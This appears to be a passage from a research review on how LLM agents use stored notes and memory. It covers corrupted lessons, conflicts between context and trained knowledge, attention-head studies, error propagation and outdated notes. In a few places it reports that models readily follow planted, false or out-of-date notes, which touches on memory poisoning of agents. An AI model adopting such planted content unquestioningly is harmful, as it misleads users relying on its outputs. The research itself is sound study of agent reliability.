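Some of the alterations were also weak. Zhao and colleagues describe corruption as reversing causes, changing conditions or replacing verbs, but their published example only replaces a few words with a marker consisting of "CORRUPTED" and a number. It leaves "perform a lookup for the exact name" intact, so an agent could follow the damaged lesson almost as well as the original. Visible markers can also prompt a model to treat the text as faulty. *HiMPO* (2026), a study of how to train agents to manage their memory, avoided such markers when corrupting tool results because a trained agent might recognise them and refuse to summarise the passage.

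Replacing a lesson with irrelevant remarks or rows of symbols has a different limitation. A sensible agent should ignore them and fall back on what it knows, so success falls only if the original lesson supplied knowledge it lacked. A stricter test would substitute a different lesson that is relevant and plausible, then check whether the agent's actions follow it.

### Notes that change what an agent does

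Chen and colleagues ran such a test with short notes about what to do and avoid. For each task, they wrote a helpful note and a plausible but wrong one, matched in length and structure. Given the wrong note, five models took its recommended first step in 63% to 72% of cases. When the wrong note stayed in the context throughout, success fell by 20.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 14.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

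These notes were condensed advice rather than trajectories, so a short text can strongly influence an agent. But the researchers wrote the notes by hand for each task, which makes them far more specific than the general advice agents often write for themselves. They also chose the 77 tasks from a larger set because notes had already changed the outcomes on one of two Qwen models, so the effects on success are larger than they would be on ordinary tasks.

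In *Is this machine playing?*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours exploring a simulated island and recorded what they learned in text files. The researchers then erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and compared the edited agent with an intact copy in five one-hour runs on each of four tasks.

One agent had found that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five. With its full notes, the agent built six towers on average, and without the notes on the rock it built two. Its scores on the other three tasks did not change, so the drop came from losing that knowledge and not from having less text. Another agent had learned to throw a block much higher by jumping as it threw. After this technique was erased from its notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a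 block on the island's highest point.

Claude could not have known these facts from training, because the researchers built the island for the study. That may be why erasing the notes had such a large effect, while scrambling general advice about web searches had almost none. The researchers erased each technique from both the agent's general knowledge and its records of past events, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lessons from that of trajectories. They also chose which three agents to edit, and the results don't show how often an agent's notes contain something this useful.

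*Hippo* (2026), which describes a system that learns from past tasks, includes a comparison that involves only lessons. One task on GitLab, a site for hosting code, asked which of the user's repositories had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was that none did. A model that had access to this answer wrote a lesson advising agents to reply "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. Agents on three related tasks retrieved the lesson and replied "N/A", although the correct answers named repositories, and they failed in all 24 attempts.

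A later version of the system produced a lesson with a procedure: open the list of projects, select the user's own, sort them by stars and check the numbers. With this lesson, agents succeeded in all 24 attempts at the same three tasks. The developers had changed two parts of the lesson-writing process between the versions, so the comparison doesn't show which change improved the lesson. It also didn't include a run without a lesson, which would show whether the procedure helped at all.

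### Influence without benefit

*VibeMemBench* gives a more cautious estimate of what specific lessons are worth. Its 111 coding tasks each come with a short record of an earlier fix in the same repository, listing the type of bug, its cause, the repair and a reusable lesson. The researchers kept only tasks on which this record had helped a reference model. They then gave the same records to other models, with four runs per task, and compared them with the everyday sentences:

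| Tasks solved (%) | No note | Record of a relevant fix | Everyday sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8 | 74.3 | 69.1 |

Each model scored 3 to 5 points higher with the relevant record than with the irrelevant text, so the record's content probably mattered a little. But every gain over having no note was small enough to be due to chance, even though the researchers had selected the tasks in a way that favoured the records.

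Raw records did worse than these short ones. On one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in all four runs without memory. When given 334 lines that the memory system A-Mem had stored from a different issue, it failed in all four. To test whether instructions left in such transcripts were misdirecting the agent, the researchers deleted the lines containing instructions from the notes in 62 cases. This recovered an average of 0.60 successful runs out of four. Deleting the same number of lines at random recovered 0.48, so most of the harm seems to have come from the length of the notes.

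Raw trajectories can also mislead when the new task belongs to a different field. In a case from *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a coding agent copied exact commands from a trajectory on another kind of task, and the commands failed. When given a more abstract lesson, the agent used it as general guidance and worked out the details itself. The study found that abstract notes transferred better between fields.

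These results are compatible with the asymmetry. Zhao and colleagues mostly gave agents successful attempts at similar tasks, where copying works well. A trajectory strongly influences the agent whether or not it helps, and whether it helps depends on how closely the old task resembles the new one. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases condensed lessons did not significantly outperform the raw trajectories they came from, and recommend that anyone proposing a method for condensing experience compare the two.

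### Tests of the design advice

Based on their findings, Zhao and colleagues recommend writing lessons that are specific to the situation, relevant to the task and easy to act on. They also recommend that harnesses supply lessons when the agent needs them, instead of always placing them at the start.

The studies of specific notes support the advice on what notes should contain, but none of them tests it directly. Researchers could do so by writing the same lesson in a vague form and a specific form, then applying Zhao and colleagues' alterations to both.

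A related remedy builds the alteration into the memory system. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the model answer a task without memory, with one candidate note, and with an altered version of that note. The system scores the note by how much it improves the answer and by whether the improvement persists after the alteration. Anchor, Yin and colleagues' system, runs its test when it stores a lesson, while this one runs it each time the agent might use a note. Testing at that point requires several extra answers per task and a way to score them, which an agent in real use often lacks. The tested version also received labels marking some notes as harmful, and a working system would have to predict those labels.

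The advice on timing has had a fuller test, in the same group's study of ExpWeaver. While reasoning about its next step, the agent can ask for relevant notes, and the harness then retrieves them. Zhao and colleagues report that this did better in nearly all settings than supplying notes once at the start or at every step. They also emptied the notes at the moments when agents asked for them, and supplied intact notes at random moments. With ReasoningBank's lessons, the scores were:

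| Score (%) | Agent chooses the moment | Same moments, notes emptied | Random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 45.3 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HotpotQA | 55.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 |

Emptying the lessons lowered scores by about 2 to 5 points, so the lessons seem to have helped somewhat when the agent asked for them. In five of the six settings, agents scored lower with intact lessons given at random moments than with empty lessons given when the agent asked for them, which suggests that a badly timed lesson can be worse than none.

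But some of these differences must be noise. In the same G-Memory experiment, Qwen3-32B queried its notes an average of 0.04 times per WebShop task, so emptying them could affect only about 4 tasks in 100, yet its score fell by 6 points.

The strongest models rarely used the option. GPT-5.2 retrieved ReasoningBank's lessons 0.00 times per task, to two decimal places, in all three environments. With ExpWeaver, that model therefore worked almost without notes, so any advantage over the other methods must come from omitting the lessons, changing the prompt or chance. Zhao and colleagues interpret the low rate as a sign that capable models need less guidance. But a model may also fail to retrieve a note it needs, as the results with Hermes suggested.

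## Experiments that set stored information against what the model already believes

Some of the lessons that Zhao and colleagues altered may have made no difference because the models could do the tasks without them. Notes that contradict the model's own answer are a harder test. Suppose an agent's note records that a software library has renamed a function, but most of the code in the model's training data uses the old name. This is a knowledge conflict. If the agent reads the note but still writes the old name, it has a use failure.

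*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), a study of memory errors in agents, gives two real cases. In one, the agent's memory listed gradio.Image() as the standard call in Gradio, a library for building web demos. When extra wording in the request favored the model's prior knowledge, the agent wrote the older gradio.inputs.Image() with a confidence of 0.955. In the other, it reverted to the function to_numpy_matrix(), which the network library NetworkX had removed in version 3.0. Answers that did follow the memory had similarly high confidence, so a confidence score would not have exposed the error. Because these two cases were selected, they don't show how often this happens.

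Most of the evidence comes from simpler experiments in which a model reads a passage and answers one question. Many of these studies use "memory" to mean what the model learned in training, so their "memorization ratios" and "memory heads" concern that knowledge rather than an agent's notes.

### Swapped names and coherent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model could answer from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They summarised such results with a memorization ratio:

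M = p(original) ÷ [p(original) + p(substitute)]

p(original) is how often the model gives the old answer, and p(substitute) is how often it gives the answer now in the passage. Answers that match neither are not counted.

For a model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on questions with new answers. The model therefore favoured its memorised answer over the passage mainly when that answer had appeared in training. The ratio on familiar answers also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memorised answers, presumably because they had learned that a passage often doesn't help.

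Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They suspected that swapping a name leaves clues to the original. A sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument is easy to distrust. They first asked each model for its answer and a supporting passage, and kept only the cases in which the model held to that answer. They then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage in support of a different answer. When models saw only such contrary passages, they usually gave way. When the context also contained support for the original answer, they resisted much more:

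| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT, memorization ratio (%) | GPT-4, memorization ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of it is reasonable, since a reader with evenly divided evidence should fall back on what they already thought. But GPT-4 kept its answer half the time even with two passages against it and one in favour, which is harder to justify, especially as many of the original answers were wrong. The order of the passages could matter as much as what the model already believed. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 83% when it came second.

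A model can give the old answer even when no passage contains it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2022 study of models that read many passages at once, still found 2% to 15% memorization after the researchers altered every passage.

### Confidence in the first answer

Both of these studies counted a model as receptive when it followed the passage and stubborn when it kept its old answer, regardless of which answer was correct. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) separated cases where the model was right from cases where the document was right. It tested models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one that contained either the original answer or an altered one.

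When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus each followed it in 90% of cases and kept their own wrong answer in 4%. When only the model's first answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong answer in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. All six models wrongly followed the document more often than they wrongly kept their own answer.

A model was less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its first answer, which Wu and colleagues measured as the probability the model had given that answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models were also less likely to follow a document whose value was further from a believable one. For the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine, GPT-4o first answered 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the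 document's figure when that was 30 mg or an altered 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Adding similar documents weakened the influence of the key one. When four similar documents accompanied the correct one, Claude Opus followed the correct document in 78% of cases, down from 90%. With the same change, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer in 38% of cases, down from 58%. Both effects might occur in a harness that retrieves five notes instead of one.

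### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

A memorization ratio gives one number for a whole set of questions. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to know which contexts change a model's answer and which subjects resist change. Their persuasion score measures how far one context c moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers a to a question q:

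ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)]

The score is zero if the context changes nothing. Its unit is the nat, the equivalent of a bit when the logarithm is natural. The susceptibility score belongs to the question. It averages the persuasion scores of all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q), summed over contexts c

This average is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. A score of zero means no context makes a difference, and the highest possible score means the context fully determines the answer.

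Du and colleagues calculated both scores for Pythia, a family of open models, on 122 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or official language. Half of the people, places and other subjects were real and half were invented. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions. The gap generally grew with model size. Contexts that mentioned the subject were far more persuasive than those that didn't. Assertive wording ("Definitely, the capital is ...") made contexts more persuasive on yes-or-no questions but not on open ones, so emphatic wording alone may not make a note effective. The scores use only the first token of each answer and depend on which contexts the researchers chose.

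An invented example shows why the model's initial confidence matters so much. Suppose a model gives the old function name a 95% chance of being right, or odds of 19 to 1. It then reads a note that an agent would be ten times as likely to write if the new name, rather than the old one, were right. Dividing 19 by 10 leaves odds of 1.9 to 1, so the old name still has about a 66% chance of being right. If the model had started at 60%, or 1.5 to 1, the same note would have lowered that chance to about 13%.

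| Chance of the old name before the note | After the note | Most likely name | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | Old | 0.42 nats |
| 60% | 13% | New | 0.48 nats |

Language models don't necessarily combine evidence this way. But if an agent always takes its most likely answer, the agent in the first row writes the old name, and an observer would conclude that it had ignored the note. In fact the note raised the new name's chance from 5% to 34%. The persuasion scores are almost the same, although only one of the agents changes its answer. (The calculation uses the answer without the note as its baseline, while Du and colleagues' formula strictly uses an average over contexts.)

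A persuasion score also counts shifts in the model's answers in any direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a targeted score, which measures how far a context shifts the answers toward a chosen set of probabilities. For a note about a renamed function, the target would be the new name.

### How the task changes the result

A model can also treat the same conflict differently depending on what the user asks it to do. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified answers that a model gave consistently, then created passages that agreed with them, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them implausibly. For example, if the model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance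 party.

They used these passages in five kinds of task, ranging from copying out a sentence to explaining both sides of the conflict. Conflict hardly affected copying, but it lowered scores when a model had to answer only from the passage or only from its own knowledge. When answering from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, even though it was told to ignore its own beliefs. When answering from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones.

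The model therefore used each source when it should have ignored it. Repeating the passage or asking for a rationale made models rely more on the context. This helped when the passage was supposed to decide the answer and hurt when it wasn't. A harness that repeats every note would presumably have the same mixed effect.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed because they had tested different situations, and predicts what should matter most in each:

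- **A document alone:** the quality of the document.
- **A document against an answer that is also in play:** how well the model knows the fact.
- **An instruction about which source to use:** the instruction.

The tests used 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each paired with a sentence giving a false answer. Wikipedia page views served as a proxy for how well a model knew each fact. To set the model's own answer against the false one, the harness showed the model's earlier answer as its previous turn in the conversation, then presented the false sentence. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

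| Followed the false sentence (%) | Alone: obscure / famous | After its own answer: obscure / famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 99 | 95 / 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 / 99 | 95 / 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 / 97 | 96 / 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 / 94 | 64 / 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 / 72 | 85 / 54 | 51 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time, so instructions had a much larger effect than fame. GPT-5.2 had difficulty in *Task Matters*, but those passages included deliberately absurd claims, while most of the false names here were believable.

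The results support the prediction about instructions best. The prediction about document quality rests on earlier studies, because every document here was a single assertive sentence. Llama also resisted documents about famous facts when the document stood alone, although the theory predicts that fame matters little in that case. Jeripity Venkata expected models to be most resistant to changing their wrong answers, but Llama gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (83% against 57%).

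Another weakness of the test of the model's own answer is that its prompt introduced the sentence with "New source disagrees", a warning that the prompt for the document alone did not contain. Some of the extra resistance may come from that warning. When the harness instead told the models in a single message what they had said before, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the false sentence 94% to 98% of the time.

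### Facts that change over time

A library's function names change, so a model may have seen both the old and new names in training. Because this gives the model less reason to be sure of either name, one would expect a note to override its belief easily.

Augenstein's keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025) describes DynamicQA, her group's dataset of facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Models were more easily persuaded by contexts that contradicted unchanging facts than by contexts that contradicted changing or disputed ones. A fact's changeability predicted resistance more consistently than its popularity did. If this holds for code, notes may be least effective for facts that change, which is where an agent most needs them.

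Part of the effect could come from the measurement. Under Du and colleagues' formula, a context that makes the model completely certain of a new answer gets a persuasion score of −ln p, where p is the answer's probability before the model saw the context. An answer that started at 5% would give a score of 3.0 nats, and one that started at 40% would give only 0.9, although the model ends up certain in both cases. Augenstein's group used an adapted score that compares the meanings of answers, but a similar limit may apply when a model already spreads its probability over several answers.

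Jeripity Venkata found no independent effect of changeability, measured by the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry. That is a weak test, because most of the facts were stable and the count included edits to any part of the entry. The question remains open for software, where a test could compare functions renamed before a model's training data ends with functions renamed afterward.

### Attention heads and the competition inside the model

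Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for the place in the network where a statement in the prompt competes with what the model already believes. They gave small models a sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" and asked for the capital. They then switched off parts of the network one at a time and recorded how the probability of the answer changed.

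In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, they found three stages:

1. Early layers enrich the representation of the words in the prompt.
2. Attention carries the question's content to the last position, where the model will produce its answer.
3. In later layers, some attention heads bring in the answer from training ("memory heads") and others copy the answer from the prompt ("context heads").

The conflict arises in the last stage, when the outputs of these heads combine. As a test, Jin and colleagues removed the heads that favoured the unwanted source. On questions about capitals, removing context heads raised the average use of the trained answer across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised use of the prompt's answer from 50.3% to 88.8%. These results are strong causal evidence because the answers changed when the researchers altered the network.

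They also gave GPT-2 XL both a correct and a false capital in the prompt. In 97.6% of cases, it chose the one it had learned. It now got that answer mainly by copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it, which may be the mechanism behind the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues saw.

Later work supports the influence of individual heads but suggests that a head's effect can depend on the form of the conflict. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) picked the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the conflict was a single swapped sentence. When the conflict was a coherent paragraph, removing two of those four instead lowered that probability, by 0.13 and 0.17. Interventions on different heads also interfered with one another. With a coherent false paragraph, the answer learned in training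 had a probability of 0.03. Changing the best head raised it to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing ten raised it to only 0.14.

Li and colleagues conclude that the same head can carry both kinds of information, depending on its input. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from their work that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects heads that help across several kinds of conflict. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies of them added in. JuICE beat the earlier removal method in most tests, but those tests also used small models and short factual questions. No one has yet identified a set of heads that determines whether a coding agent follows its notes.

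### Training and decoding methods that shift the balance

Longpre and colleagues tried to fix this by training the model on altered passages with the altered answers marked as correct. The memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered news questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%, so learning to read the passage helped even without a conflict. But accuracy on the original training questions fell by about six points.

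Other methods leave the main model's weights alone and change how it picks each token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, trained two small models, one to follow the context and one to follow its own knowledge. At each step they add the difference between the small models' scores to the large model's:

new scores = L + α(P − N)

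L holds the large model's scores for the possible next tokens, P those of the small model that follows the context, and N those of the other small model. A developer chooses α, the weight given to P − N. In an invented example, L is 3 for the old function name and 1 for the new one, while P − N is −1 for the old name and +1 for the new. With α = 0, the old name has an 88% chance. With α = 1, the two names are equally likely, and with α = 2, the new name has an 88% chance. A negative α strengthens the old belief.

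The method raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score on altered versions of the MuSiQue questions from 43 to 89 out of 100, while prompting alone raised it to 52. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 38 without help, 53 with prompting and 67 with the method. An older method, which compares one model's output with and without the context, helped Qwen but not Llama. All these scores treat the context's answer as correct, so they measure how well the model follows the context rather than whether its answers are true. In a broader comparison on realistic documents, Augenstein's group found that no method of this kind was best overall.

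Wu and colleagues tried to choose between the sources case by case. They had the model answer each question with and without the document, ranked its confidence in each answer against its confidence in other answers produced the same way, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on ClashEval rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed documents about a third as often, but the share of cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. This approach is limited in cases like the Gradio one, where the agent was highly confident in the outdated call.

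### What carries over to agents

An agent's notes may conflict with what the model already believes more often than ordinary documents do. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in passages retrieved for real fact-checking, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject the context. But an agent often writes a note because its first attempt failed. If that attempt came from a habit learned in training, the note contradicts the model's default answer, and the habit makes the same mistake more likely next time. Notes on matters that training never covered, such as the invented rules of the simulated island, don't conflict with any learned habit.

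The rest of the context may also reinforce the habit. A code repository that has used a library for years will contain many calls to the old function and perhaps one note about the new one. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the agent more likely to keep the old name. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model was more likely to keep a wrong belief if its original answer appeared anywhere in the context. A warning such as "don't use gradio.inputs.Image()" also puts the old name in the context. It would be easy to test whether this makes the warning weaker than a note that gives only the new name.

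Newer benchmarks put such conflicts into multi-step tasks. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) first records what a model believes, then gives it tools and contradictory evidence. It also follows agents through long searches, where a tool result may contradict the model's belief or the model itself may introduce a false claim. In *KC-Bench* (2026), the agent can call tools, ask the user for clarification or answer, and the benchmark checks whether the agent resolves a conflict before breaking a rule.

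Single-question tests leave out what happens after the first choice. Chen and colleagues divide a note's influence into entry (whether it changes an action), propagation (whether the change persists as new observations arrive) and recovery (whether the agent can correct a harmful change). An agent that calls a removed function will usually get an error message, which gives it a second reason to believe the note, but an outdated function that still runs produces no error.

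### Why a model should not always obey its notes

A model that always followed its context would never ignore a correct note, but it would also believe every false one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came close to this in Jeripity Venkata's test, accepting about 99% of false sentences when no other factor was involved. A model this trusting would also believe notes that an agent wrote after misreading an error or that someone else planted. Xiang and colleagues likewise found that agents gave remembered preferences more weight than evidence.

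In the odds illustration, the model is right to keep the old name, at 66% probability, if its initial 95% confidence is justified and the note shifts the odds by only a factor of 10. The mistake is the 95%, which may have been reasonable when the training data ended but doesn't account for later releases. A developer can therefore try to lower the model's confidence on subjects that change, for instance by giving it the current date and the installed library version.

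The other option is to make the note stronger evidence. If it includes the error message from the failed call, and that message independently favors the new name by another 10 to 1, the combined evidence favors the new name by 100 to 1. The probability that the old name is correct then falls from 95% to about 16%. A bare instruction to use the new name is weaker evidence, and the model can't tell whether it is a tested correction or a guess. If the note also gives the version number and the failing command, the agent can rerun the command and see which name works.

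## Experiments in which agents follow notes that are wrong or out of date

Agents also fail by acting on notes that are wrong. In *Is this machine playing?*, some agents scored lower after 30 hours of exploring the island and taking notes than agents with no experience. The researchers suspect that false beliefs in the agents' files caused this. One agent, for example, had noted that it must throw blocks to build a tower, when it could have placed them. Even a correct note can lead an agent away from a better method. The agent that lost its note about jumping before a throw placed more objects on the island's highest point without the note than with it.

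Any explanation of why agents ignore their notes also has to account for cases where they follow notes that are wrong or out of date. If models simply gave their notes too little weight, false notes would do little harm.

### Copying the output of a similar case

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that each work through a long series of tasks. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. For each task, the harness retrieves one to four similar past cases. Each case contains the earlier task and the agent's output, but no lessons drawn from them. In most of the tests, the agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

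The more a new task resembled the retrieved case, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A test with the driving agent gives better evidence, because the researchers retrieved the same cases but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better. Only the paths had changed, so errors in the stored paths must have caused some of its mistakes.

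The harness may then store the mistaken output, which becomes an example for later tasks. This is error propagation. The researchers compared four rules for what to store:

| Outputs added to memory | Health records, correct (%) | Driving, successful (%) | Network attacks, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
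| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing. Letting a model judge what to store helped the health-records agent a great deal, but the driving agent still did worse than with its starting examples, which contained correct paths. The best rule requires the correct answer to every task and stands in for a human reviewer, which few working agents have.

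### Deleting cases that lead to bad results

The harness can also judge a stored case by what happens after the agent uses it, since a case with a correct output can still be a poor example. Xiong and colleagues deleted a case once the harness had retrieved it about five times and the agent's average result on those tasks was poor. When they scored the results against correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Some of the deleted cases closely matched the new task, yet the agent's output had little in common with theirs, which Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay.

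Deletion hurt performance when a model judged the results. The network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's from 37.0% to 34.0%, probably because the judge's mistakes led to useful cases being deleted.

A second rule deleted cases that the harness had rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. With both rules and correct answers, the health-records agent reached 42.9% with 248 stored cases, compared with 38.9% and 1,012 cases when it deleted nothing. (The published formula would delete only cases that fail both tests, but the memory sizes suggest that failing either was enough.)

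### Errors that return after deletion

When a harness stores lessons as well as cases, deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons can get worse as a model rewrites them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes how an error can come back even without the old text, which it calls error reproduction. Suppose a shopping agent follows a wrong lesson to ignore size options, and some of its purchases succeed by luck. The harness stores those trajectories, and a model looks for patterns in them and writes a new lesson that a successful purchase doesn't require checking sizes. Deleting the first lesson after the trajectories were stored would not have prevented the second.

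Its remedy, anti-persistence, keeps trajectories and outcomes permanently but discards every lesson after one task. For each new task, the harness picks one of four ways to present past experience:

- **Factual records:** the agent reads similar trajectories and their outcomes directly.
- **Imitation:** a model extracts reusable patterns of action from successful trajectories.
- **Strategy:** a model turns successful trajectories into a plan with subgoals.
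- **Avoidance rules:** a model studies failed trajectories, with one success for contrast, and writes rules of the form "do NOT do X because Y".

The harness usually picks the way m with the highest score:

U(m) = r(m) + 0.5 √(ln N ÷ nₘ)

Here r(m) is the average result of that way on similar past tasks, weighted towards the most similar and most recent ones, with 0.05 subtracted whenever it needed an extra model call. N is the number of similar tasks considered, at most ten, and nₘ is how many of them used m. The second term is larger for ways the harness has seldom tried. If N is 10, it adds 0.76 for a way used once and 0.29 for a way used seven times.

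The study tested three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. After ten rounds of practice, the average success rates on new tasks across the nine combinations were:

| What the agent could use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6 |
| Stored lessons | 49.0 |
| Stored lessons and trajectories | 49.3 |
| Stored trajectories | 53.5 |
| Stored trajectories with temporary lessons (anti-persistence) | 59.9 |

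Agents with stored lessons beat agents with no memory in all nine combinations, despite the study's title. But they did worse than agents with trajectories in seven of the nine, and adding lessons to trajectories also lowered success in seven. No single way of presenting experience was best everywhere. In tests with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the best fixed choice was strategy on ALFWorld and imitation on WebShop, and choosing between the four ways beat both.

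Both conditions of a narrower comparison included lesson-writing, but the harness stored the lessons in only one. Storing them lowered success in all four settings, by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld and by 3 to 12 points in the other three.

These results show that reusing stored lessons can hurt performance, but they don't establish that errors pass from old lessons to new ones. To test this, the researchers traced which lessons had been in the agent's context when it produced the trajectories used to write each new lesson. They flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often than agents that didn't. In most of six settings, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents would fail on them whichever lessons they retrieved. Errors can also still spread in one way under anti-persistence,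 because a bad temporary lesson affects the trajectory that the harness stores.

### Notes that were correct until something changed

A note that is accurate when the agent writes it can later become wrong. Mishra and Mishra had already found that planted out-of-date records lowered success by up to 25 points. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete reversal in which tool was right for a task. A simulated agent had to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks, split into four phases of 40. In the reversal phase, the right tool changed although the tasks looked the same. A second version of the test used real files and software libraries.

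| Success during the reversal | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every entry (append-only) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Clears its memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Retires contradicted entries (TEPA) | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Overwriting old entries did no better than keeping them all, at 0.210. In this test, the overwriting method recorded only successes. An agent that keeps choosing the old tool has no success to record, so the old entry stays.

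TEPA stores each entry as a key and a value. The key states what the entry is about, such as a type of task and file, and the value is the tool that worked. The system counts how often later evidence supports the entry (s) or contradicts it (f), and estimates the chance that it is still valid:

q = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

It retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the entry's recent success rate falls below 0.34 with at least three recent outcomes. The second condition matters most for an entry with a long record. After 40 successes, it would take 95 contradictions to bring q below 0.3, but two contradictions in a window of three recent outcomes are enough to meet the second condition. Retired entries are hidden from the agent but stay in an archive, and they can return if the facts change back.

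A fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools in these two tests. It relied on its stored entries by design, so the 0.21 result can't show how often a language model would do so. TEPA also beat a version that cleared its memory exactly when the phase changed (0.812), so something besides removing old entries must have contributed to its score.

A third test, also without a language model, involved users whose preferences changed. During the reversal, a system that kept every entry scored 0.138, compared with 0.837 for one with no memory. A version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them scored about the same as no memory over the whole test. Retiring entries had prevented the harm, but memory still brought no benefit.

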